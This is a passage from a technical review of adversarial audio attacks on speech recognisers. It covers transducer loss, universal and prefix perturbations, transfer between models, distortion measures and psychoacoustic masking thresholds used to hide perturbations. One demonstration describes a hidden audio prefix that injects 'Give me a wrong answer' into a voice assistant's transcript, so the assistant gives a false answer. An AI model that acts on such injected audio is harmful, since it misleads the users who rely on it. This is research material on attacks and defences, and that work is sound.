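Transducers also use the earlier tokens to predict the next one, but they work through the recording frame by frame. *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) adds a null symbol, the blank (ε), to the vocabulary. At each step, the model either outputs a token and stays at the same frame, or outputs a blank and moves to the next. Deleting the blanks from the output gives the text.

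Write p(k | i, u) for the probability of symbol k at frame i after the first u tokens of the target. The probability of an alignment is the product of these values along its path. The loss, as *Minimum Latency Training of Sequence Transducers for Streaming End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2022) defines it, is the negative logarithm of the sum over all alignments:

transducer loss = −log Σ_alignments Π p(k | i, u).

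For a clip of two frames and the one-word target "no", the model might give these probabilities:

| | "no", before it has output "no" | Blank, before it has output "no" | Blank, after it has output "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Frame 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The word can come in either frame. The alignment "no" ε ε has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243, and ε "no" ε has 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.270. The probabilities sum to 0.513, so the loss is 0.67. As in token cross-entropy, each token's probability is conditioned on the correct earlier tokens.

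### One universal attack on three designs

Lu, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, attacked an attention model, a transducer and a CTC model, using each model's own training loss. All three had similar Conformer encoders and the same training data, which makes the comparison of output designs unusually clean. Each four-second perturbation had to work on every recording, and they either mixed it into the start of the speech or played it before the speech. The table shows exact matches on the clean LibriSpeech test set.

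| Target and placement | Attention | Transducer | CTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text, added to the speech | 99.4% | 14.7% | 3.3% |
| "thank you", added to the speech | 98.7% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Empty text, before the speech | 99.5% | 41.2% | 1.3% |
| "thank you", before the speech | 99.9% | 35.7% | 0% |

The first model is so vulnerable because its decoder attends only to the perturbed opening, as a plot of the attention weights shows. The decoder outputs the target and the end-of-text token, then skips the remaining frames. The other two designs must process every frame, so clean speech after the perturbation can still produce words. When Lu and colleagues added the perturbation to the speech, its success on the transducer dropped sharply for recordings longer than four seconds.

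Playing the adversarial audio as a prefix to the speech worked about equally well at every length. Lu and colleagues suspect that the prefix leaves the transducer's recurrent decoder in a state where it cannot align the speech that follows.

These attacks on the transducer were very loud. The max-norm limit was 32,768, the full 16-bit range, and the prefix for the empty text peaked only 3.5 dB below the speech, compared with 31 dB below on the attention model. Lowering the limit to 4,000 reduced success on the transducer from 41.2% to 28.6%, and lowering it to 2,000 reduced success to 3.3%.

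The order reversed when Lu and colleagues ran an untargeted universal attack, with a WER of 76.0% for the attention model, 87.5% for the transducer and 106.1% for CTC. The CTC model is therefore not robust in general. It resisted a single perturbation that had to erase every sentence, but the 2018 attack shows that CTC models offer little resistance to a perturbation optimised for one recording. The transducer result has the same limitation.

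*GhostPrefix* reports full replacement of the transcript only for models with token decoders. For five CTC models, its prefixes put a chosen phrase in front of the transcript on 94% to 99.9% of recordings, but adding a phrase there requires control of only the opening frames.

Long targets were difficult even on Lu and colleagues' attention model. A prefix for "to be or not to be" worked on 66.9% of recordings, but extending the target with "that is the question" cut this to 1.6%. *GhostPrefix* reports much higher rates for a five-word sentence, but it used larger models and a different optimiser, so it is hard to say whether universal attacks have improved or the newer decoders are easier to steer.

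### Transfer between models

The silencing prefixes did not transfer to other model sizes. Raina and colleagues tested the prefixes they had built for Whisper tiny and medium on three other sizes each, and silenced 0% of the recordings every time. They argue that all the models associate ordinary words with the same sounds, whereas the end-of-text token corresponds to no real sound, so each model associates it with different sounds.

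To test this, they compared where each model places the end-of-text token relative to tokens that have a sound. Between tiny.en and base.en, its position differed by 12.1, against an average of 3.5 for tokens with a sound, as their argument predicts. But between the multilingual tiny and medium models it differed by only 4.2, less than the average of 6.2, and the prefix still failed to transfer, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

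Optimising one prefix against several models helped in some cases. Raina and colleagues built a prefix on four English-only models. It silenced tiny.en on 95.1% of recordings and medium.en on 98.3%, but had no effect on base.en or small.en, even though both were among the four.

*GhostPrefix* leaves transfer to closed commercial systems for future work, but one of its demonstrations gives some evidence about it. The attackers played a prefix near a voice assistant that used Whisper while Zoom transcribed the same conversation. The assistant's transcript began with "Give me a wrong answer", and the assistant named Albuquerque as the capital of the United States. Zoom transcribed only the user's question. *GhostPrefix* presents this as evidence that the prefix is hard to notice, but it is at least as good evidence that the prefix did not work on Zoom's recogniser.

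Untargeted perturbations have a better chance of working on other recognisers, because they can succeed by causing any error. *DUAP* (2026) builds a universal perturbation on the small version of Whisper from 500 LibriSpeech recordings, and tests it on DeepSpeech 2 and on commercial services from Tencent, Alibaba and iFlytek. It counts an attack as successful if the character error rate reaches 50%. Garbled text can meet that threshold, so a high success rate would not mean that the attacker controls what the other recognisers write.

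## Norms, decibel distance and signal-to-noise ratio

The distortion figures given so far include a max-norm limit of 0.02, a perturbation 31 dB below the speech, and a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 35 dB. Each describes the size of the perturbation δ, but the same perturbation can look tiny by one measure and large by another.

### The p-norms

A norm turns a list of numbers into a single size. For a perturbation with N samples, the p-norm is

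‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_N|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the p-norm is the L1 norm, the sum of the samples' absolute values. With p = 2, it is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. As p grows, the largest absolute value has more influence on the result, and in the limit the p-norm becomes the max-norm, ‖δ‖_∞, which equals that value. For example, the perturbation (3, −4, 0, 0) has an L1 norm of 7, an L2 norm of 5 and a max-norm of 4. Its p-norm with p = 10 is 4.02, already close to the max-norm.

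Norms depend on the scale of the samples. A max-norm limit of 0.05, for samples between −1 and 1, is about 1,638 on the 16-bit scale. The L2 norm also grows with the length of the recording. A perturbation of ±100 at every sample has an L2 norm of 12,649 over one second and 28,284 over five, though the longer one is no louder. Dividing by √N removes the dependence on length and gives the root-mean-square (RMS) level, which is 100 in both cases. The square of the RMS level is the power, written P_δ for the perturbation and P_x for the original.

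### Two measures in decibels

The decibel distance compares peaks:

dB_x(δ) = 20·log10(max|δ| / max|x|).

Carlini and Wagner define decibel distance as the level of the perturbation δ minus the level of the original audio x, where a signal's level is max 20·log10(x_i) over its samples. Their printed formula omits the absolute value of x_i. Negative numbers have no real logarithm, so a program that followed the formula literally and skipped negative samples would measure only the highest positive sample. On a clip that ranges from −10,000 to +6,000, it would underestimate the peak by 4.4 dB.

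Later papers, including one by Lu and colleagues and *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2019), also omit the absolute value from the formula. The latter describes the formula as the max-norm converted to decibels, which is correct only with the absolute value. One of its attacks took a single gradient-sign step of 1,024 on the audio and had a distortion of −19.26 dB, so the clips must have peaked at around 9,400 on average.

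The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares power:

SNR = 10·log10(P_x / P_δ).

The factor is 10 rather than 20 because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, and squaring a number doubles its logarithm. The same quantity can therefore be written as 20·log10(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂). *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) and *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) use this form.

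For a fixed clip, max|x| and ‖x‖₂ are constants, so the decibel distance is the max-norm of δ on a logarithmic scale, and the SNR is the L2 norm of δ on a logarithmic scale with the sign reversed. Doubling every sample of δ raises dB_x by 6 dB and lowers the SNR by 6 dB. An attacker who wants a quiet perturbation aims for a more negative dB_x and a higher SNR.

Unlike plain norms, decibel measures account for the loudness of the original clip, so the same norm can correspond to different decibel values on different clips. *WaveGuard* (2021), which tests a defence built on audio transformations, starts its attacks on DeepSpeech with a max-norm limit of 500 and calls distortion at that level "fairly perceptible". This limit is −26 dB relative to a clip that peaks at 10,000, but −6 dB, or half the peak amplitude of the speech, relative to a quiet clip that peaks at 1,000.

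### A hiss, a click and a tone

For example, a one-second clip might have 16,000 samples, a peak of 10,000 and an RMS level of 2,000. Changing every sample by +100 or −100 at random adds a sound like a hiss, while changing a single sample by 100 adds a faint click at most.

| Measure | Hiss | Click |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 1,600,000 | 100 |
| L2 norm | 12,649 | 100 |
| Max-norm | 100 | 100 |
| Decibel distance | −40 dB | −40 dB |
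| SNR | 26 dB | 68 dB |

Both perturbations have the same peak, so their decibel distances are equal. Their SNRs differ by 42 dB because the hiss has 16,000 times the power of the other, and 10·log10(16,000) ≈ 42.

The gap between the two measures depends on how peaky each signal is. Engineers call the ratio of peak to RMS level the crest factor. In decibels,

SNR = −dB_x(δ) + crest factor of δ − crest factor of x.

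The clip has a crest factor of 14 dB, since its peak is five times its RMS level. The hiss has a crest factor of 0 dB because all its samples have the same magnitude, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 40 + 0 − 14 = 26 dB. The click has a crest factor of 42 dB, so the ratio is 40 + 42 − 14 = 68 dB.

For this reason, converting Carlini and Wagner's mean of −31 dB into an SNR requires the audio. On this clip, a perturbation at −31 dB would have an SNR of 17 dB if every sample were at the peak level, and 31 dB if it had the same peak-to-RMS ratio as the speech. The noise in a 2018 result of −31 dB and a later result of 27 dB SNR could be equally strong, or could differ by 10 dB in either direction.

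Decibel distance and SNR miss some audible differences. A pure tone at 1,000 Hz with a peak of 100 has a decibel distance of −40 dB on this clip and an SNR of 29 dB. Shuffling the tone's samples into a random order changes it from a whistle to a hiss, but every p-norm, the decibel distance and the SNR stay the same because the sample values are the same. Whether the speech hides either sound depends on which frequencies the speech contains at that moment, and p-norms don't take frequency into account.

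### What the published percentages mean

A figure in decibels corresponds to two different percentages, one for amplitude and one for power.

| Level below the original | Amplitude | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 31.6% | 10% |
| 14 dB | 20% | 4% |
| 20 dB | 10% | 1% |
| 31 dB | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| 38 dB | 1.3% | 0.016% |
| 45 dB | 0.56% | 0.003% |

The percentage for power is always smaller, which makes it attractive for describing a perturbation. For example, the figure of less than 4% that Yuan and colleagues gave for songs fed to the recogniser as files is a percentage of power.

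The versions that Yuan and colleagues optimised for loudspeakers had SNRs of only 1.3 and 1.7 dB. Their perturbations had 74% and 68% of the song's power, or 86% and 82% of its amplitude. Yuan and colleagues call these perturbations "slightly bigger", but examples of the same two commands fed to the recogniser as files had SNRs of 14.8 and 15.8 dB, so the loudspeaker versions had 22 and 26 times as much noise power relative to the song.

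Carlini and Wagner's abstract promises audio that is "over 99.9% similar" to the original, without saying how they measured similarity. Their mean distortion of −31 dB fits the claim if the percentage refers to power, since squaring 2.8% gives 0.08% and leaves 99.92%. It does not fit an amplitude reading, which would leave 97.2%. A perturbation with 0.1% of the amplitude would have to be at −60 dB, well outside their 95% interval of −15 to −45 dB. The power reading is therefore likely, though it is an inference. (It also squares a ratio of peaks, which isn't the same as a ratio of average powers.)

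A figure in "dB" may be neither of these two measures. *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) reports distortion in "dB" with a formula that, as printed, is 10·log of the altered audio's intensity divided by the original's. Because the formula uses the complete altered audio and not the perturbation alone, the hiss on the example clip would score almost exactly 0 dB, since adding it hardly changes the total intensity. The paper describes most of its distortion as quieter than the original signal, which suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the reported values measure only the added sound.

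### Keeping the perturbation within a limit

To impose a max-norm limit, the attacker clips each sample separately. An L2 limit ε applies to the perturbation as a whole, so when δ exceeds it the attacker scales every sample down by the same factor:

δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂).

A limit on the SNR becomes an L2 limit by a short rearrangement. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* gives it as

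ε = ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−s/20),

where s is the lowest SNR allowed. For the example clip and s = 30 dB, ε is 8,000. The hiss of ±100 exceeds this, so the attacker multiplies it by 0.63, which leaves ±63. But the same limit would let through a single click of 8,000, only 1.9 dB below the peak of the speech, because all the permitted energy can go into one sample.

Nafez and colleagues avoid such clicks by converting their limit of 27 dB SNR into a max-norm limit instead:

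‖δ‖_∞ ≤ √(P_x / 10^(27/10)).

On the example clip, the max-norm limit is 89. A perturbation of ±89 at every sample has an SNR of exactly 27 dB, and any other perturbation within the limit has a higher SNR. The limit is stricter than requiring an SNR of at least 27 dB, because it also excludes many perturbations that meet that requirement but occasionally exceed ±89.

The other way to keep δ small is to penalise its size in the weighted sum. Carlini and Wagner's search oscillated when this penalty was dB_x(δ), which uses the max-norm. The max-norm's gradient is zero for every sample except the loudest, so the penalty does not reduce the others.

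A perturbation with two samples is enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose the attack succeeds when δ₁ + δ₂ is at least 20. The best solution is (10, 10), with a max-norm of 10. The attacker minimises

max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|) + max(20 − δ₁ − δ₂, 0)

by plain gradient descent with a step size of 1, and has reached (10.5, 9.5):

1. The samples add up to 20, so the attack succeeds and the loss has no slope. The penalty lowers the larger sample by 1, which gives (9.5, 9.5).
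2. The samples now add up to 19 and the attack fails. The loss raises both by 1, while the penalty lowers one of them by 1. The result is (10.5, 9.5) or (9.5, 10.5).
3. The first step applies again.

The search alternates between a failed attack and one that is louder than necessary. It never reaches (10, 10). A smaller step size would make the swings smaller but would not end them.

The squared L2 norm behaves better because its slope at each sample is 2δ_i, so the penalty acts on all the samples and reduces the largest most. With a step size of 0.01, it shrinks each sample by 2% per step. In the example, the loss raises both samples equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged, while the penalty shrinks that difference by 2% per step, so the two samples move towards equal values.

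An L2 penalty alone still allows individual samples to stand out, as the click of 8,000 did. Carlini and Wagner therefore combined the penalty with a cap τ on the decibel distance, which they lowered after each success:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · loss(x + δ, t) subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ.

Lowering the cap step by step minimises the peak, so gradient descent minimises only a smooth penalty. On a clip that peaks at 10,000, a starting cap of −20 dB limits each sample of the perturbation to 1,000. If every success lowers the limit to 80% of its value, six successes bring it to 262, or −31.6 dB.

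Qin and colleagues published a version that specifies all the numerical settings. They drop the L2 penalty and use only the token cross-entropy and a max-norm limit, which starts at 2,000. Each of the 1,000 steps moves every sample by 100 in the direction that lowers the loss, then clips δ to the limit. After every tenth step, the algorithm checks the transcript. If it matches the target, the new limit is 0.8 times the current limit or the peak of δ, whichever is lower. For example, if a perturbation succeeds with a peak of 700 while the limit is 2,000, the next limit is 560.

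This procedure tends to produce something like the hiss in the example. When the limit is 50 or less, a step of 100 moves a sample from anywhere in its permitted range to one end of it, so every sample that moves ends up at the limit. Even at higher limits, the objective does not favour making a sample smaller than it has to be. Qin and colleagues observe that a max-norm attack adds a small perturbation consistently throughout the recording, including where the original is quiet.

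Because the limit keeps falling, its starting value is a poor guide to the final distortion. *WaveGuard* lists the maximum distortion of earlier attacks as 100 for Carlini and Wagner and 400 for Qin and colleagues. Qin and colleagues started with a limit of 2,000, and in their simulated rooms they added 400 to a limit that had already worked. The final limit there was therefore higher than 400 and varied from clip to clip.

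### One loud peak

The decibel distance depends on only two samples, the loudest in the original and the loudest in the perturbation. Suppose someone knocks the microphone during the example recording and produces a single sample of 30,000. The decibel distance falls from −40 to −49.5 dB, even though the rest of the speech and the hiss are unchanged. The knock adds only 1.4% to the energy of the clip, so the SNR rises by 0.06 dB.

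A single unusually large sample in the perturbation can raise the decibel distance substantially while barely changing the SNR. If the hiss is ±100 everywhere except for one sample of 1,000, the decibel distance rises to −20 dB, while the SNR falls by less than 0.03 dB.

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, replaced the peaks with averages:

dB_x,mean(δ) = 20·log10(mean|δ| / mean|x|).

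Since the mean absolute sample is the L1 norm divided by N, this measure is the L1 norm on a logarithmic scale. Each recording is also split into a vocal part, the continuous stretch that contains about 95% of the energy, and a background part, which is everything before and after it.

Vadillo and Santana measured the distortion caused by perturbations for a recogniser of one-word commands such as "yes" and "stop". Each perturbation had to work on every recording of one command. Under the usual peak-based measure, average distortion was below −40 dB for every class except recordings without speech, where it was −29.5 dB. They report that earlier work treated anything below −32 dB as acceptable, and about nine in ten perturbed commands met that threshold.

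The mean-based measure gave different results outside the vocal part, where the distortion was above −32 dB for a great majority of recordings and above −20 dB for about half. In the vocal part, it was almost always well below −32 dB. The perturbation was small relative to the speech but not to the surrounding near-silence, which is plentiful in a one-second recording of a short word.

The two measures can rank clips in opposite orders. The audio samples published with *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* include one at −30 dB by the usual measure and −13 dB by the new one. Another is quieter by the usual measure, at −35 dB, but louder by the new one, at −8 dB.

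### Pauses and the segmental SNR

The SNR uses every sample, but it compares totals over the whole clip, so it doesn't depend on when the noise occurs. Suppose the first half of a clip is speech with a power of 8,000,000 and the second half is a pause with faint room noise, at a power of 100. The average power is close to 4,000,000, as in the earlier example, and a hiss of ±100 throughout gives an SNR of 26 dB. If the attacker moves nearly all of the hiss under the speech, with ±141 in the first half and ±10 in the second, the SNR is still 26 dB, but the power of the hiss in the pause falls from 100 times that of the room noise to the same level.

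The segmental SNR cuts the recording into K short segments, computes an SNR for each, and averages the results:

segmental SNR = (1/K) · Σ_k 10·log10(Σx² / Σδ²),

where the inner sums run over the samples in segment k. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, used segments of 16 ms, or 256 samples at 16 kHz. If every segment within a half of the example clip has the same power, the results are:

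| Perturbation | SNR, speech | SNR, pause | SNR, whole clip | Segmental SNR | Decibel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±100 throughout | 29 dB | −20 dB | 26 dB | 4.5 dB | −40 dB |
| ±141 in speech, ±10 in the pause | 26 dB | 0 dB | 26 dB | 13 dB | −37 dB |

The second perturbation scores 8.5 dB better on segmental SNR. The two are equal on plain SNR, and the first scores better on decibel distance. A listener would probably find the second less noticeable, in line with the segmental SNR, because noise is easier to hear in a pause than under speech.

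If a segment of x is digital silence, with every sample zero, and δ is not zero there, the segment's SNR is minus infinity and so is the average. If δ is zero throughout a segment and x is not, both are plus infinity. The published formula has no rule for either case, so software has to skip or cap such segments, and different choices give different results.

Eisenhofer and colleagues consider segmental SNR more accurate than plain SNR when the two signals are aligned, but only an approximation of perceived noise. When they attacked an ordinary Kaldi model, the successful examples had an average segmental SNR of 5.8 dB for speech, 11.8 dB for birdsong and 23.3 dB for music. They attribute the high values for music to its wider dynamic range, and say that the absolute amount of noise was similar and the music sounded just as distorted. The 17 dB gap between speech and music is therefore weak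 evidence that the attack on music is harder to hear.

An average segmental SNR also cannot be converted into a percentage, because averaging logarithms gives the typical ratio within a segment, not the ratio of the total energies. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested a defence that removes sound people cannot hear. Against a strict setting of it, only two of 50 attacks succeeded, with an average segmental SNR of −15.6 dB. They say that the perturbations had on average ten times more energy than the original audio, whereas a plain SNR of −15.6 dB would mean 36 times. Neither figure follows from the segmental average.

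The segmental SNR can't distinguish the tone from the hiss either, because shuffling the tone's samples within each 16 ms segment turns it into noise without changing the energy of any segment.

### Measures in papers from 2025 and 2026

The SNR and its variants are now the most common distortion measures. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* keeps the 2018 attack on DeepSpeech but reports its distortion as an SNR. *Hearing the Unspoken* sets a limit of 20 dB SNR and converts it into an RMS level, which would be 200 on the example clip. To compare all methods at the same distortion budget, it replaces one earlier attack's max-norm limit with this SNR limit and rescales plain white noise to match.

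Two papers on related tasks use the scale-invariant SNR, which ignores changes in volume. *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks models that combine audio with two other kinds of input, computes it by subtracting the mean from both signals, finding the multiple of the original closest to the altered audio, and comparing the energy of that multiple with the energy of the remainder. If an attacker only turns a recording down to 90% of its volume, the perturbation is −0.1x and the ordinary SNR is 20 dB, but the scale-invariant SNR is infinite because the remainder is zero. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reports the scale-invariant SNR with the mean squared error, which equals P_δ, and PESQ, a speech-quality score. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* also reports its SNR with two such scores, POLQA and ESTOI.

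Max-norm limits, such as the one in *GhostPrefix*, remain common for adversarial prefixes. A prefix comes before the speech and is not mixed with it, so there are no overlapping speech samples from which to compute a sample-by-sample SNR.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* alters features of the speech and uses a vocoder to generate new audio from them. To show how close the result is to the original, it reports the correlation between their Mel spectrograms rather than any waveform measure. The correlation was 0.9733 for a representative clip.

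A waveform norm would be almost meaningless for that attack, because the norm is only informative when the two signals line up sample by sample. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone x by half a millisecond turns every peak into a trough, so the delayed tone minus the original is −2x. The SNR is then −6 dB and the decibel distance is +6 dB, though a listener would hear the same tone. Generated speech can have many small timing shifts like this.

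### Why attackers still use norms

Norms take little compute, which matters because an attack that runs for 5,000 steps must compute them at every step. For a five-second clip, the max-norm requires one pass through 80,000 samples, and the L2 norm requires one multiplication and one addition per sample. The squared L2 norm also has a simple gradient, 2δ, which does not require computing a spectrum.

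These metrics are also easy to reproduce. Two people with the same pair of files get the same SNR, since the formula has no settings. Segmental SNR requires choosing a segment length and a rule for silence, and a measure based on hearing requires many more choices.

Norms are useful as a fixed budget in experiments where nobody claims that the result is inaudible. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) used a max-norm of 100 to compare an optimised perturbation with random noise. The optimised perturbation had a success rate of 65%, far above that of the noise, so the direction of the change clearly matters as well as its size. The comparison slightly favours the attack, though, because uniform random noise between −100 and 100 has an RMS level of 58, while an optimised perturbation with the same max-norm can reach an RMS level of 100, which is 4.8 dB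 more power. Matching the SNR instead would have removed that advantage.

Perturbations limited only by a plain norm have to be louder to achieve the same effect. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested attacks on systems that clean up noisy speech. It compared five ways of limiting the perturbation, from ordinary projected gradient descent to a method based on frequency masking. When the simpler methods were adjusted to damage intelligibility as much as the frequency-masking method did, their perturbations had to be louder and easier to hear.

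Qin and colleagues make the same objection to norms, arguing that a small p-norm usually makes a changed image look identical to the original but does not do the same for sound. Their attack still begins with a max-norm limit. They found it hard to push a large perturbation below the masking threshold while fooling the recogniser, so they first use the norm to find a small perturbation that fools it, then remove the limit.

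## The masking threshold and how it is computed

The masking threshold, θ_x, is the estimated level below which the original audio hides an added sound, for each short window of the recording x and each frequency. Unlike a norm, it takes into account the frequency of the added sound and what else is playing at that moment. It depends only on x, so the attacker computes it once, before changing any samples.

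### What people fail to hear

The threshold in quiet is the level of the faintest tone a person can hear when nothing else is playing. Qin and colleagues approximate it with

T_q(F) = 3.64·F^(−0.8) − 6.5·e^(−0.6(F − 3.3)²) + 0.001·F⁴,

where F is the frequency in kHz and the result is a sound pressure level, an absolute measure of how strong a sound is in the air. (The decibels in the previous section only compared two signals.)

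| Frequency | Threshold in quiet |
|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 23.0 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 3.4 dB |
| 3,300 Hz | −5.0 dB |
| 8,000 Hz | 4.8 dB |

A hum at 100 Hz therefore has to be 28 dB stronger than a whistle at 3,300 Hz before anyone notices it.

Frequency masking raises this threshold when another sound is playing. A loud sound, the masker, hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a 50 dB tone at 840 Hz hides a 32 dB tone at 850 Hz.

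How close in frequency two sounds must be for one to mask the other depends on the ear's critical bands. Sounds within one band interfere strongly with one another, and the ear roughly adds their energy together. The bands are about 100 Hz wide at low frequencies, 160 Hz at 1 kHz and 1,300 Hz at 7 kHz. In 1961 Eberhard Zwicker proposed the Bark scale, which divides the main range of hearing into 24 critical bands, each one Bark wide. A masker's effect has a similar shape anywhere on this scale, so the models use Bark rather than hertz.

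In temporal masking, a loud sound hides quieter ones at the same frequency shortly before and after it. Xu and colleagues put the effect at about 20 ms before the sound and 100 to 200 ms after it.

These thresholds come from listening experiments that asked people whether they could hear a test sound alongside a masker. Audio coding researchers then turned the results into algorithms. An MP3 encoder, which follows an MPEG standard, saves space by storing parts of the spectrum less precisely, and it uses a masking model to find where listeners won't notice the errors. An attacker can use the same model to choose where to put a perturbation.

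### Finding the maskers

Qin and colleagues describe their version of the computation in an appendix. They divide the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, with a new window starting every 512 samples. At 16 kHz, a window lasts 128 ms and a new one starts every 32 ms. The Fourier transform of a window gives the level at 1,025 frequencies, or bins, spaced 7.8 Hz apart. A five-second clip has 153 full windows, so it needs about 157,000 threshold values, one for each bin in each window.

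The power of each bin in decibels is

p_x(k) = 10·log10 |s_x(k)/N|²,

where s_x(k) is the Fourier coefficient and N is 2,048. These values depend on the scale of the samples and do not show how loud the sound is in a room. Qin and colleagues therefore shift them so that the loudest bin is at 96 dB:

p̄_x(k) = 96 − max p_x + p_x(k).

The perturbation is shifted by the same amount as the speech. If the loudest bin of the speech has a raw level of 60 dB, both move up by 36 dB, so a raw perturbation level of 5 dB in some bin becomes 41 dB.

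As printed, the maximum is over the frequencies of a single window. This would raise the faint room noise in a pause until its loudest bin was also at 96 dB, and the threshold would then allow as much noise in the pause as under the speech. Schönherr and colleagues avoid this problem by using one maximum for the whole recording, which is probably what Qin and colleagues intended.

A bin counts as a masker if it passes three tests:

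1. Its level is at least as high as that of the bins on either side.
2. It is at or above the threshold in quiet, since a sound that nobody can hear can't hide another.
3. It is the strongest within 0.5 Bark of its frequency.

The masker's level also includes the power of the two neighbouring frequency bins, so a peak of 69 dB between two bins of 60 dB becomes a masker of 70 dB.

### One masker at 1 kHz

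The next step converts the masker's frequency to Bark:

b(f) = 13·arctan(0.76f/1000) + 3.5·arctan((f/7500)²).

For 1,000 Hz the first term is 8.45 and the second 0.06, so the masker lies at 8.5 Bark.

The appendix prints the last term as 3.5·arctan(f/7500)², with the square outside the arctangent, and Xu and colleagues repeat this. The error changes the result by less than 0.001 Bark at 1,000 Hz, but it grows with frequency. At 7,700 Hz, where Zwicker's 21st band ends, the correct formula gives 21.1 Bark and the printed one gives 20.5.

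A masker m with level L_m hides sounds at bin k up to the level

T_m(k) = L_m + offset + spread.

The offset is −6.025 − 0.275·b_m, where b_m is the masker's position in Bark. It is needed because a masker can only hide sounds that are somewhat weaker than itself. The spread describes how the effect fades with the distance Δb from the masker, again in Bark:

- below the masker (Δb negative), the spread is 27·Δb
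- above the masker (Δb positive), it is (−27 + 0.37·max(L_m − 40, 0))·Δb

For a 70 dB masker at 1 kHz, the offset is −8.4 dB, so the threshold at the masker's own frequency is 61.6 dB. The threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark below that frequency and by 15.9 dB per Bark above it, where the slope is −27 + 0.37 × 30.

| Position | Frequency | Masker's threshold | Threshold in quiet | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
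| 2 Bark below | 716 Hz | 7.6 dB | 4.6 dB | 9.4 dB |
| 1 Bark below | 851 Hz | 34.6 dB | 4.0 dB | 34.6 dB |
| At the masker | 1,000 Hz | 61.6 dB | 3.4 dB | 61.6 dB |
| 1 Bark above | 1,166 Hz | 45.7 dB | 2.8 dB | 45.7 dB |
| 2 Bark above | 1,354 Hz | 29.8 dB | 2.2 dB | 29.8 dB |

Masking spreads further up in frequency than down. The perturbation that counted as 41 dB would be hidden at 1,166 Hz but would exceed the threshold by 6 dB at 851 Hz, though both frequencies are one Bark from the masker. The asymmetry grows as the masker gets louder. If the masker rises from 60 to 70 dB, the threshold rises by 13.7 dB one Bark above it but by only 10 dB one Bark below.

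The same formulas agree with Xu and colleagues' example, in which a 50 dB tone at 840 Hz masks a 32 dB tone at 850 Hz. They give a masking threshold of about 40 dB at 850 Hz, well above the quieter tone.

The last column of the table combines the individual thresholds with the threshold in quiet:

θ_x(k) = 10·log10(10^(T_q(k)/10) + Σ_m 10^(T_m(k)/10)).

Qin and colleagues describe masking as additive in the logarithmic domain, but their formula converts the decibels to powers, adds the powers, and converts the sum back to decibels. Two maskers that each give a threshold of 40 dB at some frequency therefore give 43 dB together, not 80 dB. Usually one term dominates the sum, as in four of the five rows.

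(The formula for the threshold in quiet applies only from 20 Hz upwards. At 0 Hz, the first bin, it divides by zero, so a program has to treat the lowest bins separately.)

The resulting threshold distinguishes the tone from the hiss, which no norm could do. Suppose the 70 dB masker is the only one, and the attacker adds a 55 dB tone at 1,166 Hz. The tone is 9 dB above the threshold, so it is audible under the model. A hiss with the same total power spreads over all the bins and reaches only about 27 dB in each. That level is below the threshold at 1,166 Hz and even at 1,354 Hz, but far above the threshold at 716 Hz, where the masker has almost no effect. To hide the hiss, the attacker would have to move its energy to frequencies near the masker.

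### Thresholds taken from MP3

Schönherr and colleagues had already taken their thresholds from the psychoacoustic model of MP3, which they trace to Zwicker's experiments. They process the audio in buffers of 1,024 samples (64 ms), half as long as Qin and colleagues' windows. Each buffer contains the current block of audio and the previous one, for comparison. The model groups frequencies into the MP3 standard's scale factor bands, which follow the Bark scale, and computes each band's energy. It then sets a threshold for each band, whereas Qin and colleagues start from individual spectral peaks.

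The two models use almost the same reference level, since Schönherr and colleagues set the loudest bin to 95 dB. They measure the change to the audio as

D(t,k) = 20·log10(|S(t,k) − M(t,k)| / max|S|),

where S and M are the spectra of the original and the altered audio. A change with 1/1,000 of the amplitude of the loudest bin gives −60 dB. The formula puts the loudest bin at 0 dB while the thresholds put it at 95 dB, so one of the two needs a shift before they can be compared. With the shift, the change in the example counts as 35 dB.

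Szurley and Kolter, like Ettenhofer and colleagues, follow the MPEG model more closely than Qin and colleagues do. Both groups treat tonal maskers, such as a whistle or a steady vowel, separately from noise-like maskers, such as an "s". Szurley and Kolter also compare the two kinds within a sliding window and discard some maskers before computing the threshold.

Attackers then adjust the thresholds by more than any of these differences. Schönherr and colleagues found the thresholds so tight that they tested easier attacks, which were allowed to exceed them by 10 to 50 dB. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* instead lowers every threshold by 12 dB to make up for faults in the masking models, because listeners in earlier studies could still detect perturbations made with these models.

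### The volume and the listener

Setting the loudest bin to 96 dB means assuming a playback volume, which the attacker doesn't control. Most people would probably listen at a lower level, because 96 dB is loud for speech.

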